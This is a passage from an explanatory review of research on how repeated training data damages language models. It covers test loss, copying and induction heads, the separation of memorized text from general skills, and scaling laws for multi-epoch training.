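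Another gap in the regression is that it predicts no harm from repeating the whole corpus, because least squares finds the same weights when every example is repeated equally often as when each appears once. Linear models that learn step by step can even benefit from repetition. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) finds that the first few passes over a dataset are worth almost as much as new data, and then the gain levels off. *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse* (2025) also finds that reuse can improve a linear model's test performance up to a point.

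Language models do eventually get worse when the whole training set is repeated. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained transformers repeatedly on 10 million to 100 million tokens of web text. At a fixed model size, test loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose. They reproduced a late rise in a random-feature model, which passes its inputs through a fixed random layer and trains only the weights after it. The rise appeared when the number of trainable weights equalled the number of examples, even without noise in the answers. A statistical account can therefore include this kind of harm too, but it has to model how the weights change during training, which least squares does not do.

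An experiment could help distinguish between the two statistical accounts. Yang and colleagues attribute the late rise in their theory to differences between models with different random features, and averaging the predictions of several models reduces that rise. Averaging would not help the least-squares learner, because every fit to the same visible inputs gives the same weights. Researchers could train several language models on the same small repeated pool and average their predictions. If most of the damage remained, it would more likely come from errors that the models share, as in the regression.

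The regression also explains little about which abilities suffer. In the simplified case, the extra error affects new inputs that resemble the repeated examples, but not inputs perpendicular to them. That fits poorly with the 2022 finding that models trained on repeated English text did worse on Python than their loss on English implied. And because the regression measures a single overall error on a single task, it can't predict Hernandez and colleagues' finding that repetition damages copying from context more than other skills.

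## Damage to copying and induction heads

Test loss averages over every token in the held-out text, so it can't show whether repeated data harms some skills more than others. Hernandez and colleagues therefore tested copying separately and found that repeated data damaged it much more than the change in test loss suggested. They also found that induction heads were weaker, but it is far less certain that this caused the rise in test loss.

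### The Harry Potter test

The main copying test measured each model's loss on the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, pasted 11 times in a row. The paragraph has 1,463 characters, so all 11 copies fit easily in the models' context window. A model that copies well should easily predict everything after the first copy.

For each model size and repeated fraction, the team took the worst result across the repeat counts and compared it with the copying loss of clean models. At a repeated fraction of 3%, models of several sizes copied only as well as clean models a third as large. Measured by test loss, the same fraction reduced effective model size by at most 1.15x. Repetition harmed copying more than test loss at every fraction they tried.

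The size of the gap depends partly on the unit. If clean models of different sizes copy almost equally well, a small rise in copying loss will look like a large drop in effective size. The two figures also come from different methods, interpolation between clean models for copying and a power-law fit for test loss. The 3x figure is good evidence that copying suffered, but not that it suffered "more than twice as much" in any absolute sense.

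Another version of the test measured the loss on each successive copy of the paragraph, without converting it into model size. Most models predicted each new copy a little better than the one before. But for two-layer models with 50% repeated data, the loss at the worst repeat count was much higher and didn't fall at all from copy to copy, so seeing earlier copies didn't help the model predict later ones.

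The passages might have been too long, since the model had to look back over a whole paragraph to find the matching words. To check, the team repeated only the passage's first 125 characters. The two-layer model still learned almost nothing from the extra copies. The worst repeat count also harmed in-context learning in general (the fall in loss from early to late tokens of ordinary test documents), though less than it harmed copying.

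One weakness of the test is that the passage is famous. Books made up about a third of the team's text corpus, and the opening of *Harry Potter* is widely quoted online, so larger models may have already memorized parts of it. The clean models had the same advantage, but a test with meaningless text avoids the problem.

### Prefix matching

The prefix-matching score uses a random sequence, shown twice. If the sequence has n tokens, the token at position i in the second copy first appeared at position i − n, and the token that followed it is at i − n + 1. A head's score is its average attention to that following token:

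score = (1/n) × Σ attention(i → i − n + 1), summed over i = n + 1 to 2n

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) uses this formula, normally with sequences of 50 tokens. A perfect induction head would score 1, and a head that spread its attention evenly over all the tokens so far would score about 0.01.

In the 2022 experiment, 3% repeated data at the worst repeat count reduced effective model size on this score by an average of 1.47x. The paper's summary gives the same result as a 32% reduction (1/1.47 is 0.68). Another passage reports a 2x reduction at the same repeated fraction, without explaining the difference. Both figures are larger than the 1.15x maximum for test loss and smaller than the 3x for copying.

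Unlike copying, prefix matching generally suffered more than test loss only at low repeated fractions, between 3% and 20%. One exception was a 1.5M-parameter model with 50% repeated data. Its test loss matched that of a clean model with 30,000 parameters, but its prefix-matching score matched that of one with 2,000, and it could no longer copy paragraphs at all. The two clean-model sizes are extrapolations, but the prefix-matching score had clearly collapsed.

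Python loss showed almost the opposite pattern, with disproportionate damage mostly when a large fraction of the training data was repeated. The skill that suffers most therefore changes with the amount of repeated data, which makes it harder to attribute all the damage to a single mechanism.

The prefix-matching score is also an imperfect measure of copying, because it measures where a head attends but not whether the head then makes the attended token more likely. A head could keep a good score while the rest of the model outweighs its prediction. This might explain why copying suffered disproportionately at high repeated fractions when prefix matching mostly didn't.

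A model can also copy without the usual attention pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) added a training-loss penalty that discouraged prefix matching. At two penalty strengths, prefix-matching scores fell but the models still learned to continue repeated random sequences. One model's heads attended to a position next to the expected one and read the information from there. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a model has lost the ability to copy, but the 2022 team's separate copying test shows that their models had become worse at it.

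### What a damaged model gets wrong

Hernandez and colleagues also trained attention-only transformers with one or two layers, which are easier to analyze. They compared the probabilities that a clean model and one trained on 10% repeated data gave to each token in the *Harry Potter* paragraph. Surnames were the most useful words to check, because the paragraph repeats them and the easiest way to predict a repeated name is to copy it.

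| Model | Token to predict | Clean model | Model with repeated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | "ters" after "Pot", the last three times "Potters" appears | over 97% | under 4% |
| Two layers | "ley" the second time "Dursley" appears | 92% | 10% |
| Two layers | "leys" the second time "Dursleys" appears | 44% | 4.9% |
| Two layers | "ley" in "unDursleyish" | 68% | 0.4% |

"UnDursleyish" is an example of fuzzy copying, where the model has to reuse part of a name inside a new word. The clean model's odds of getting "ley" right were about 500 times higher.

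In the two-layer comparison, the model trained on repeated data did slightly better on a few tokens, with odds about 1.1 times higher. The researchers picked the table's examples from a single paragraph because the differences were large, so these examples show what a copying failure looks like but not how often it happens.

The one-layer model needs a different explanation from the two-layer one, because an induction head requires at least two layers. A one-layer model copies with skip-trigrams instead. A skip-trigram is a learned association between three tokens that needn't be next to each other. For example, if "ter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Pot", the model makes "ter" more likely. A related skip-trigram makes "ters" more likely in the same situation. Written out, the pattern looks just like induction:

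[Pot][ter] … [Pot] → [ter] or [ters]

An induction head works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, while a skip-trigram works only for tokens the model has learned to associate. A one-layer model can copy "Potter" because it has learned that "Pot" and "ter" go together, but it couldn't copy a name made of tokens it had never associated.

### Did weaker heads cause the higher loss?

Hernandez and colleagues suggest that memorizing the repeated data disrupts the model's mechanism for copying. In the two-layer model that gained nothing from extra copies of the paragraph, they think a skip-trigram head may have replaced the induction head entirely. This is plausible because skip-trigrams store associations between particular tokens, which helps a model recite particular documents. An induction head helps with a memorized sentence only if part of it has already appeared in the same context.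 But the researchers' explanation is tentative, and they don't report a test that identifies the new head or shows what it stores.

The one-layer models are the strongest evidence against the claim that losing induction heads causes the damage. They have no induction heads, yet repeated data made them worse at copying names, and their test loss also peaked at an intermediate number of repeats. The linear regression of Chudnovsky and colleagues has a similar peak, and it has no attention heads. Repeated data can therefore do harm without damaging induction heads.

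This objection doesn't refute the broader claim that memorization damages whatever mechanism a model uses to copy. But the one-layer result is hard to square with the idea that skip-trigrams take over, because the skip-trigrams themselves suffered in that model. Perhaps skip-trigrams that help predict phrases in the repeated pool displace more useful skip-trigrams in a one-layer model and the induction head in a two-layer model. That would reconcile the two results, but Hernandez and colleagues didn't show that it happens.

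The team looked for direct signs of how the induction head was failing. In an attention-only model, researchers can calculate how much each head adds to each logit, the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities. The team did this for two-layer models reading the *Harry Potter* paragraph twice. A weakened induction head would add less to the correct token's logit. If the induction head still worked but other heads were interfering, those heads would contribute more than they do in a clean model. The team saw weak signs of both but no clear evidence of either.

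"Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data" shows that memorization, weaker prefix matching, worse copying and higher test loss tend to occur together. Its main gap is that it includes no experiments that intervene on the heads, such as switching off the induction heads of a clean model to see whether its test loss rises by a similar amount, or restoring the heads of a damaged model to see whether it recovers. Memorization could therefore be harming many parts of the network at once, with the damage to induction heads just one of the more visible effects.

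Hernandez and colleagues also take the joint decline of induction heads and copying as extra evidence that induction heads are responsible for in-context learning. This inference is reasonable but limited, because their explanation of the damage already relies on induction heads doing the copying, and the same correlation can't fully support both claims.

Copying failures could account for much of the rise in test loss if they are common. With 10% repeated data, the worst repeat count raises an 800M model's test loss by roughly 0.1 nats per token. When the probability given to a correct token falls from 68% to 0.4%, the loss on that token rises by about 5 nats, so one such failure in every 50 tokens would explain the whole rise. This estimate combines a large model's test loss with a tiny model's copying failure, and most failures are surely milder. Hernandez and colleagues compared individual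 tokens in only one paragraph. Researchers could investigate this further by splitting the rise in test loss between tokens that appeared earlier in the same document and tokens that didn't.

### Repetition can help induction heads form

The repetition that damages induction heads is different from the kind they exist to exploit. An induction head uses repetition within a context, as when a name comes up several times in one article. The 2022 experiment repeated whole documents across training, so the same article appeared many times, usually in separate contexts.

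Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) report in *The emergence of sparse attention* that repetition within a training example and repetition across examples can both speed up the formation of induction heads. They trained small transformers on an artificial recall task, in which the model reads a list of pairs, such as A–X, B–Y and C–Z, then sees B and has to answer Y. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. Repeating the queried item several times in the same list sped up learning by up to about 4x. Drawing the query more often from a favoured set of two tokens, so that the same queries recurred across training examples, sped it up by about 2x. The researchers measured both gains on test data without repetition.

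One explanation for the gains uses a simplified attention layer that has to find the one relevant token among T tokens, each represented by d numbers, and learn what to do with it. At first, the layer attends equally to every token, so the relevant one gets only 1/T of the attention and the output weights learn slowly. Until those weights improve, the layer gets little signal about where to attend. Once the attention and the output weights both start to improve, each speeds up the other, and the loss drops suddenly after a long plateau. The length of the plateau is roughly proportional to T√d.

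If the relevant token appears B times in the context, the plateau becomes B times shorter. If one particular token fills the relevant position with probability p, the plateau is proportional to

T√d / √(p²d + (1 − p)²)

With d = 64, setting p = 0.5 makes the plateau about 4 times shorter, while p = 0.1 shortens it by only 17%. The layer quickly learns how to handle the frequent token and in doing so learns where to attend, which helps it learn all the other tokens.

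However, repeating material across examples helps only temporarily. Repetition slows learning in the long run in the simplified model, and too much of it led to overfitting in the transformers. For instance, when the queried item appears several times in a list, a model can choose the most frequent answer, which fails on lists without repeats. With large amounts of repetition, test accuracy sometimes began to rise only late in training. These results are compatible with the 2022 experiment because repetition across examples can help a copying mechanism form and still harm the finished model.

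### Evidence from natural text

Repetition within a context also matters for models trained on ordinary text. Aoyama and colleagues trained two-layer models with 50 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, selecting the text to vary the share of passages that contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. Induction heads became stronger as this share increased, and none formed at the lowest share, 30%. But more repetition didn't clearly make the heads form earlier, unlike in Zucchet and colleagues' recall task.

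In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) came closer to the 2022 experiment by duplicating actual training samples. They used four models with 14 to 160 million parameters from Pythia, a family of openly released language models. First they estimated how much each training sample contributed to an induction head's prefix matching, using a method that approximates the effect of giving a sample more weight. Then they retrained the models over the period when induction heads form, either duplicating the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total) or leaving them out.

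Duplicating the influential samples made induction heads form faster, and removing those samples made the heads form later. Duplicating or removing the same number of random samples had little effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. This is stronger evidence of a causal link than the 2022 correlation, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some other effect of the chosen samples could be responsible.

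The most influential samples were often full of internal repetition, such as XML and LaTeX files. Some were junk, such as "Aczg" repeated in a long string. The heads therefore benefited mostly from the repetition inside a sample, and the extra copies gave the model more of it. Random samples contain less internal repetition, which may be why duplicating them did so little. Their lack of effect doesn't contradict the 2022 findings either, because a few extra copies give a model little chance to memorize anything.

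Variety still matters, even for data that promotes induction heads. Chen and colleagues used a language model to extract patterns from the influential samples and write programs that generated more text with the same patterns. Small amounts of this synthetic text worked better than natural samples, but when they added 100,000 samples, the natural ones did better, probably because the synthetic ones came from a limited number of templates.

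*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically how a lack of variety in training data can produce a shortcut instead of an induction head. It studies a one-layer transformer whose input already includes each token's predecessor, so one layer is enough for induction. In each training sequence, a trigger token appears twice, and the model has to copy the token that followed it the first time. The same number of filler tokens, ℓ, comes before each trigger, so the answer is always in the middle of the sequence. The model can get every training example right either by looking for the trigger or by learning which position to copy from.

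Which method the model learns depends on how varied the filler lengths are. If length ℓ has probability q(ℓ), Kawata and colleagues measure the lack of variety as

largest q(ℓ)/ℓ ÷ sum of all q(ℓ)/ℓ

This ratio is 1 with a single length and about 0.24 with five equally likely lengths from 10 to 14. They prove that the model learns a working induction head when the ratio is low enough and relies on position when the ratio is too high. The positional shortcut fails on new sequences whose two stretches of filler differ in length. The model needs more variety when there are more trigger tokens.

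A small pool of repeated documents also lacks variety, so it might similarly favour shortcuts over general copying. But the comparison is limited, because when only 3% or 10% of the training text is repeated, the rest should still offer plenty of varied examples for an induction head to learn from.

### Heads that never form and heads that fade

These later experiments are mostly about how induction heads form, while Hernandez and colleagues measured models that had finished training. Their damaged models may never have formed proper induction heads, or may have formed and later lost them.

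For an 800M model with 100 repeats, the second possibility seems more likely. Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form within roughly the first 5 billion tokens. If the copies are spread evenly over 100 billion tokens, the model has seen the pool only about 5 times by then, probably too few to memorize much. For the 1.5M model, the middle of the harmful band is nearly 8,000 repeats, so the model would have seen its pool about 400 times by then, and memorization could have begun before the heads formed. Prefix-matching scores from several points in training would show which happened, but the 2022 paper doesn't report them.

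A change in a head's score wouldn't show how much the model relies on that head. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13 to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was a sequence of 20 random tokens, repeated once. The exercises made the induction heads more active, but the models didn't consistently get better at learning tasks from a few examples. On one group of simple tasks, the largest model did best when trained on natural text alone.

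Sabry and Belz also removed heads, which the 2022 team had not done. Removing the 2% of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores hurt in-context learning more than removing the same number at random. Models trained only on natural text had the largest relative drop, even though the exercises had made induction heads more active in the other models. The extra activity seems to have been spread across redundant heads. The 1.47x reduction in prefix matching could therefore be serious or fairly harmless, depending on how much the model relied on the heads that weakened.

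No one appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 head measurements. Chudnovsky and colleagues didn't measure induction heads or copying in their 2026 rerun. Their models have 3 to 14 layers, enough for induction heads, so the same tests would work on them.

A stronger test would combine their design with the method of Chen and colleagues. Researchers could train a model at its worst repeat count, replace some of the fresh text with samples known to strengthen induction heads, and make the same swap for a clean model as a comparison. If the heads recovered and most of the excess test loss disappeared, damage to the heads would be a likely cause of the harm. If the test loss stayed high even though the heads recovered, their decline would look more like a side effect of memorization.

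## Whether memorization and general skills share parameters

Memorized text can compete with general skills in several ways, and each leads to a different result if the model later loses the text.

- The text may take up parameters that general skills would otherwise use. Losing it would free them, and more training on fresh text should then bring the model up to the level of a clean one.
- Updates from the repeated documents may overwrite what the model learns from fresh text. The harm should then start to fade once the repeats leave the training data, even if the model still remembers them.
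- A general mechanism such as an induction head may never form properly because memorizing came first. Removing the text wouldn't supply the missing mechanism, so test loss would stay high until the model had built it.

The linear regression suggests another possibility. Its memorized examples distort weights that every prediction uses, so undoing the memorization would lower test loss without retraining.

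### Tuning a damaged model on Python

Hernandez and colleagues came closest to testing this when they fine-tuned a model on Python, continuing its training on a new kind of data. The model had been pre-trained on English text with the number of repeats that harmed it most. For comparison, they fine-tuned a model pre-trained on text without repeats and trained another on Python from scratch.

The damaged model lost most of its memory of the pool early in tuning, but it did worse on Python than either of the other models. Its loss matched that of a from-scratch model about 1.6 times smaller. The paper is inconsistent about the source of this number. The results section attributes it to an 800M model with 50% repeated data, whose effective size before tuning was 10x smaller than its actual size. The discussion attributes it to 90% repeated data and a 73x reduction. The 90% figure is more likely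 to be right because it also appears in the caption to the learning curves.

The difference between 73x (or 10x) and 1.6x doesn't show how much the model recovered from the original damage, because the earlier figures measure loss on English and the later one measures loss on Python.

Even so, the simplest storage explanation does not easily account for a gap of 1.6x. The model had apparently forgotten the pool, and the Python training ran to about 100 billion tokens, which should have been enough to put the freed parameters to use. Yet pre-training on the repeated data was worse than starting from random parameters, an effect Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. Some damage outlasted the memorized text. The model may have lacked a mechanism it needed, or its parameters may have had values from which training can improve only slowly. The team halved the learning rate for tuning, which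 could make a bad starting point harder to leave, but the model pre-trained on clean text was tuned at the same reduced rate and did better.

The caption, however, describes the damaged model as much worse for several billion tokens and then catching up with the model pre-trained on clean text. If it did catch up, repetition delayed learning without limiting it, which is hard to reconcile with a lasting gap. The delay is about as long as induction heads take to form, as the missing-mechanism explanation would predict, but the team didn't report measuring the heads during tuning. Tuning on fresh English would be a better test, because researchers could measure the damage on the same kind of text before and after tuning.

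### Which skills survive weight editing

Researchers can also remove memorized text without retraining by deleting parts of a model's weights. If the model still has a skill afterward, that skill probably relies on other parts of the weights.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to choose which weight directions to delete. Curvature measures how sharply the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. A memorized passage depends on precise weights, so moving them in certain directions quickly ruins the recitation. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature mostly disappears when averaged over a lot of text. Directions that many texts rely on remain curved in the average. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove recitation first.

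The method works on one weight matrix W at a time. It needs two averages over a sample of text: A, which describes how the matrix's inputs vary together, and G, which does the same for the gradients at its output. The researchers use the eigenvectors of G and A, written uᵢ and vⱼ, to split the matrix into simple pieces:

W = Σ Cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Cᵢⱼ is the size of a piece, and the piece's estimated curvature is λᵢ × μⱼ, the product of the two matching eigenvalues. The researchers kept just enough of the most curved pieces to account for 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

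They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, an openly released language model with 7 billion parameters. They edited only three of its 32 MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately. After the edit, the model's recitation of a set of memorized training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. Its recitation of famous historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to tune the method, fell to 16.1%. Other abilities declined by very different amounts.

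| Ability | Share of the original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Part of this pattern follows from the method, which deletes the pieces that matter least to average text. The differences between skills are more informative. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on countries' largest cities hardly changed. Arithmetic may depend on memorized sums or on precise calculations that little other text uses, and Merullo and colleagues can't yet tell which.

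Recitation and logical reasoning therefore seem to use mostly different weights, while recitation overlaps more with arithmetic and rare facts. The separation is incomplete, because perplexity on ordinary text (the exponential of the loss) rose from 19.04 to 22.84. This means the loss rose by about 0.18 nats per token, close to the 0.2-nat gap between 400M and 800M models in Hernandez and colleagues' round figures, though the models and test texts differ. The researchers also don't claim to have erased the memories, which may resurface after further training. Memories of the pool that the 2022 models seemed to forget may resurface too.

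The edit immediately improved an image classifier's general performance. Merullo and colleagues had given 10% of the training images random labels, which the classifier could only memorize. The edit cut its recall of those labels from 81.6% to 3.5% and raised its accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%. The regression would predict this if memorized examples distort shared weights. Ordinary text has no random labels, however, and the edit made the language model slightly worse.

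Attention heads also contribute to recitation. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, froze the weights of GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and trained an on-off switch for each head. Training rewarded switching heads off, provided that loss on Wikipedia text didn't rise, and 729 of the 1,200 heads ended up off. The full model could recite 5,540 passages from a 32-token prompt. With those heads off, it could still recite 473 of them, and perplexity on Wikipedia text improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 heads at random instead raised perplexity to about 147.

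This doesn't show that general skills don't depend on those heads. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro chose the heads using one part of the Wikipedia benchmark and tested the result on another, so the improvement may partly reflect adaptation to Wikipedia. They didn't test copying from context, the skill that repetition harmed most at low repeated fractions. Their recitation measure is also sensitive to small changes. If an edit independently changed the model's top choice for 5% of tokens, only about a fifth of 32-token passages would remain intact.

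When the researchers instead used a benchmark that tests predicting a passage's last word, training switched off a different set of heads, and recitation again fell. Memorized text therefore appears to depend on many heads at once. But neither team edited models known to have been harmed by repeated data, so their results help locate memorized text but don't show what it displaced.

### Giving memorized text its own neurons

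How easily memorized text can be removed from a model depends on the kind of text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained a model on 20,000 short stories seen once and 100 stories seen 128 times. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then tried to find the neurons responsible for memorization and switch them off.

Their better method removed the random strings with little damage to the rest of the model. It removed ordinary stories less effectively and did more harm to predictions on new stories. It may therefore work poorly on the 2022 models, whose repeated data was also ordinary text. For a simplified two-layer linear network, the researchers proved that gradient descent favours solutions with small weights. These solutions reuse features that the network already needs for general predictions, so training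 doesn't arrive at the solution that keeps memorization in separate features.

An obvious remedy, training separate neurons for memorization and general skills, worked poorly when Ghosal and colleagues tested it. They let repeated stories update only the neurons reserved for memorization, and unrepeated stories update only the others. The model learned more slowly and ended with a worse loss on new stories, partly because its general neurons learned nothing from the repeated ones. Switching off the reserved neurons raised the loss further, because they had been active throughout training and the general neurons had come to depend on their output.

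Memorization Sinks are a gentler version of the same idea. In each MLP layer, 70% of the neurons are shared and active for every document, and the other 30% are sinks. Each document has an ID that switches on the same 30% of the sinks every time the document appears. After training, the researchers switch off all the sinks.

Every document can update the shared neurons, so they learn whatever is useful across documents. They also begin to memorize individual documents, but updates from other documents keep erasing what they memorized. A document's sinks are inactive for most other documents, so they lose less between its appearances, and memorization builds up in them. Once the sinks help predict the document well, training on it pushes the shared neurons less to memorize it. The shared neurons also can't depend on any particular sink, because each one is usually off.

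With the sinks switched off, the model predicted new stories about as well as a normally trained model. Its loss on the repeated stories was about two-thirds that of a model that had never memorized them, while the normally trained model's loss on them was close to zero. The sinks therefore held much of the memorized text, though some remained in the shared neurons.

Ghosal and colleagues found a similar result with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 and 2 billion tokens of mostly web text with some repeated stories. Removing the sinks closed at least half the gap between loss on the repeated stories and loss on new ones. Loss on new stories was close to what normal training with repeats gave, and as good as or better than what training on deduplicated data gave.

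General skills evidently don't need to share so many parameters with memorized text, but normal training mixes the two. The researchers saw the overwriting directly when they showed a model one story every 40 steps. Under normal training, the model's loss on that story fell sharply each time it appeared and rose again in between, and these swings continued late into training. The swings were smaller with sinks.

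These experiments don't show that sinks would prevent the damage found in 2022, because repeating the stories improved predictions on new stories here and left no harm to prevent. To test this, researchers would need to train a model with sinks at the repeat count that harms it most and check whether test loss falls to the clean baseline. The method also reduced general performance more in smaller models, which makes sense if setting aside 30% of the neurons does more harm when there are few to begin with. Developers would also need to know which documents are copies. The method tolerated wrong IDs for 10% of repeats but worked much less well at 50%.

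### Frequent tasks and rare ones

The same kind of overwriting may help explain why model size matters. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, began with a network that learns 32 regression tasks, some much more common than others. The tasks share a layer with room for a limited number of features. The researchers proved that the best such layer keeps the features with the highest utility:

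utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose one task supplies 85% of the examples and another 15%, and each has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the examples gives utilities of 0.85, 0.21 and 0.09 for the common task, and 0.15, 0.04 and 0.02 for the rare one. A network with room for two features learns only the common task's top two. A network with room for three also learns the rare task's strongest feature.

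Gradients enforce this ranking during training. A task changes the network only to the extent that the network still gets it wrong, and the combined update from the common tasks can be no larger than

2 × √(highest utility among the common tasks × part of those tasks still unlearned)

A wide network learns the common tasks almost completely, after which training on them barely changes its weights and doesn't erase its progress on a rare task. A narrow network never finishes learning the common tasks, so training on them keeps undoing that progress. When Huang and colleagues withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, narrow networks learned a little each time it appeared and lost it before the next, while wide networks kept some of it and built on it.

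They found a similar pattern in OLMo language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 210 billion tokens. They inserted made-up tasks into the training text, such as judging how two arbitrary tokens compare in a hidden order. The tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from about 1,000 examples per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned rarer tasks and did well on pairs of tokens they hadn't seen in training. Delivering the same number of examples in larger, less frequent groups made the task harder to learn.

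Huang and colleagues also measured whether ordinary text pushed the most relevant neurons in the direction the inserted task needed. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity averaged 0.10 for the 20M model, with a spread of 0.09, and almost exactly zero for the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02. The small model's positive average means that ordinary text pushed slightly in the task's favour, which doesn't itself show harm. The larger spread is better evidence of interference, because it means that unrelated text kept disturbing those neurons.

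A repeated document resembles a frequent task. If a model sees it 100 times, its wording is 100 times as common as that of a document seen once, and memorizing it removes nearly all the loss on its tokens. Memorizing it may therefore be more useful than learning a general pattern that helps slightly in many documents. Larger models also retain more between appearances, so they may need fewer repeats to memorize a document. That would help explain why the most harmful number of repeats falls as models grow, which results from the toy networks that stored repeated examples couldn't account for.

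But by itself, this account predicts that performance improves steadily with size. A wider network keeps everything a narrower one keeps, adds features from further down the ranking, and has less interference. Test loss can stall while the extra room goes to memorized documents, but it can't rise to a peak the way it does in double descent.

The harm relative to a clean baseline could still be greatest at a middle size. Suppose 20 repeated documents rank just below the 80 most useful general features, and each takes up as much room as one feature. A network with room for 80 features stores none of the documents and loses nothing. Networks with room for 100 and 1,000 features store all 20, so they perform like clean networks with room for 80 and 980, respectively. Huang and colleagues don't consider this case, but it follows from their ranking.

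The ranking only partly explains the language-model results. In the example, storing 20 documents displaces exactly 20 features, whereas the language models lost more than the pool's estimated share of their capacity. Because utility depends on a document's share of training, the ranking, like the toy networks, also wrongly predicts that longer training raises the repeat count that does the most harm.

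## When repeated data does little harm or helps

Repeating a whole corpus a few times does little harm, and it helps a developer who has run out of new text. A second pass usually gives a lower test loss than stopping after the first, but a slightly higher one than training on the same amount of fresh text. The small-pool experiments compared repeated text only with fresh text.

### Early evidence from whole-corpus repetition

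In 2022, the year of the first small-pool experiment, Meta trained Galactica, a language model for science, for about 4.25 passes over its whole corpus. Its loss on held-out text kept falling, except that in the two largest versions, with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters, it levelled off or rose before falling further. This looks like double descent over training time. The later passes still helped, but the falling loss doesn't show how much better the models would have been with fresh text.

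Muennighoff and colleagues made that comparison in 2023 and found that about four passes over a corpus were nearly as good as the same number of fresh tokens. Their formula treats repeated text as a smaller amount of fresh text:

effective tokens = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))]

The first few repeats help almost as much as new data, and later ones add less and less. With the fitted constant R* at about 7.75, four passes over the data are equivalent to one pass over 3.5 times as many unique tokens. Sixteen passes are equivalent to 7.6 times as many, and no number of passes exceeds 8.75 times.

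This formula only discounts repeated tokens, so repeats can become worthless but never harmful. It therefore can't produce the result Chai and Xiong found, where about a quarter of repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text.

### A penalty for extra passes

The law in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* counts every repeated token at full value and adds a separate penalty for overfitting:

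L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × R)^β + P × (R − 1) × N/U

The first three terms are the usual scaling law, with all U × R training tokens treated as fresh. The last term is a penalty that grows with the number of extra passes, R − 1, and with the number of parameters per unique token, N/U. P is a fitted constant. With a single pass, the penalty is zero.

Repeats therefore help and harm at the same time. The table applies the fitted constants to a 250-million-parameter model trained on 200 million unique tokens. It leaves out the terms that don't change with the number of passes.

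| Passes | Loss due to limited data (nats) | Penalty (nats) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 |

Eight passes are close to the best choice here. Sixteen are no better than four and take four times the compute. A model with 500 million parameters would have twice the penalty and do best with about five passes.

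The researchers trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of web text, with up to 16 passes, but they fitted the penalty only to repeated-data runs with models of 25 million to 500 million parameters. On those runs, the simple penalty law explained 95% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. A version with three more constants explained 99%. In that version, the penalty grows faster than the number of extra passes, roughly as (R − 1)^1.7.

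The team also tested whether the fuller penalty law works for larger models. With 500 million unique tokens and a fixed compute budget, the usual scaling law predicts the best results from a 700M model trained for 10 passes, while the penalty law predicts them from a 2.2B model trained for 3. The team trained both, and the larger model reached a lower perplexity, 17.73 compared with 20.44, a difference of about 0.14 nats per token.

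The form of the penalty seems to carry over to other experiments better than its size does. When the researchers fitted the simple law to Muennighoff and colleagues' published data, which include runs of up to 64 passes, it again beat the older formula, but P was about eight times smaller. Switching from one web corpus to a more heavily filtered one changed P by only 5%, so something else in the training set-up probably explains the difference. Anyone using the law would need to fit P to their own runs.

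### Weight decay and noisy inputs

Stronger weight decay reduces the penalty, P, but raises the estimated floor under the loss. P fell from 0.023 at the standard strength of 0.1 to 0.013 at 0.5, 0.007 at 1.0 (the reduction of about 70% mentioned earlier) and 0.0008 at 3.0. The estimated floor rose from 1.84 nats at the standard strength to 2.05 at 1.0 and 2.79 at 3.0. With a single pass over the data, a strength of 1.0 gave a worse model than the standard strength at every compute budget.

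Strong weight decay therefore helps when compute is plentiful and unique text is scarce. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, the law's best plan under standard weight decay was a 3B model trained for 2 passes, which reached a perplexity of 23.13. Under strong weight decay, it was a 1B model trained for 6 passes, which reached 20.34.

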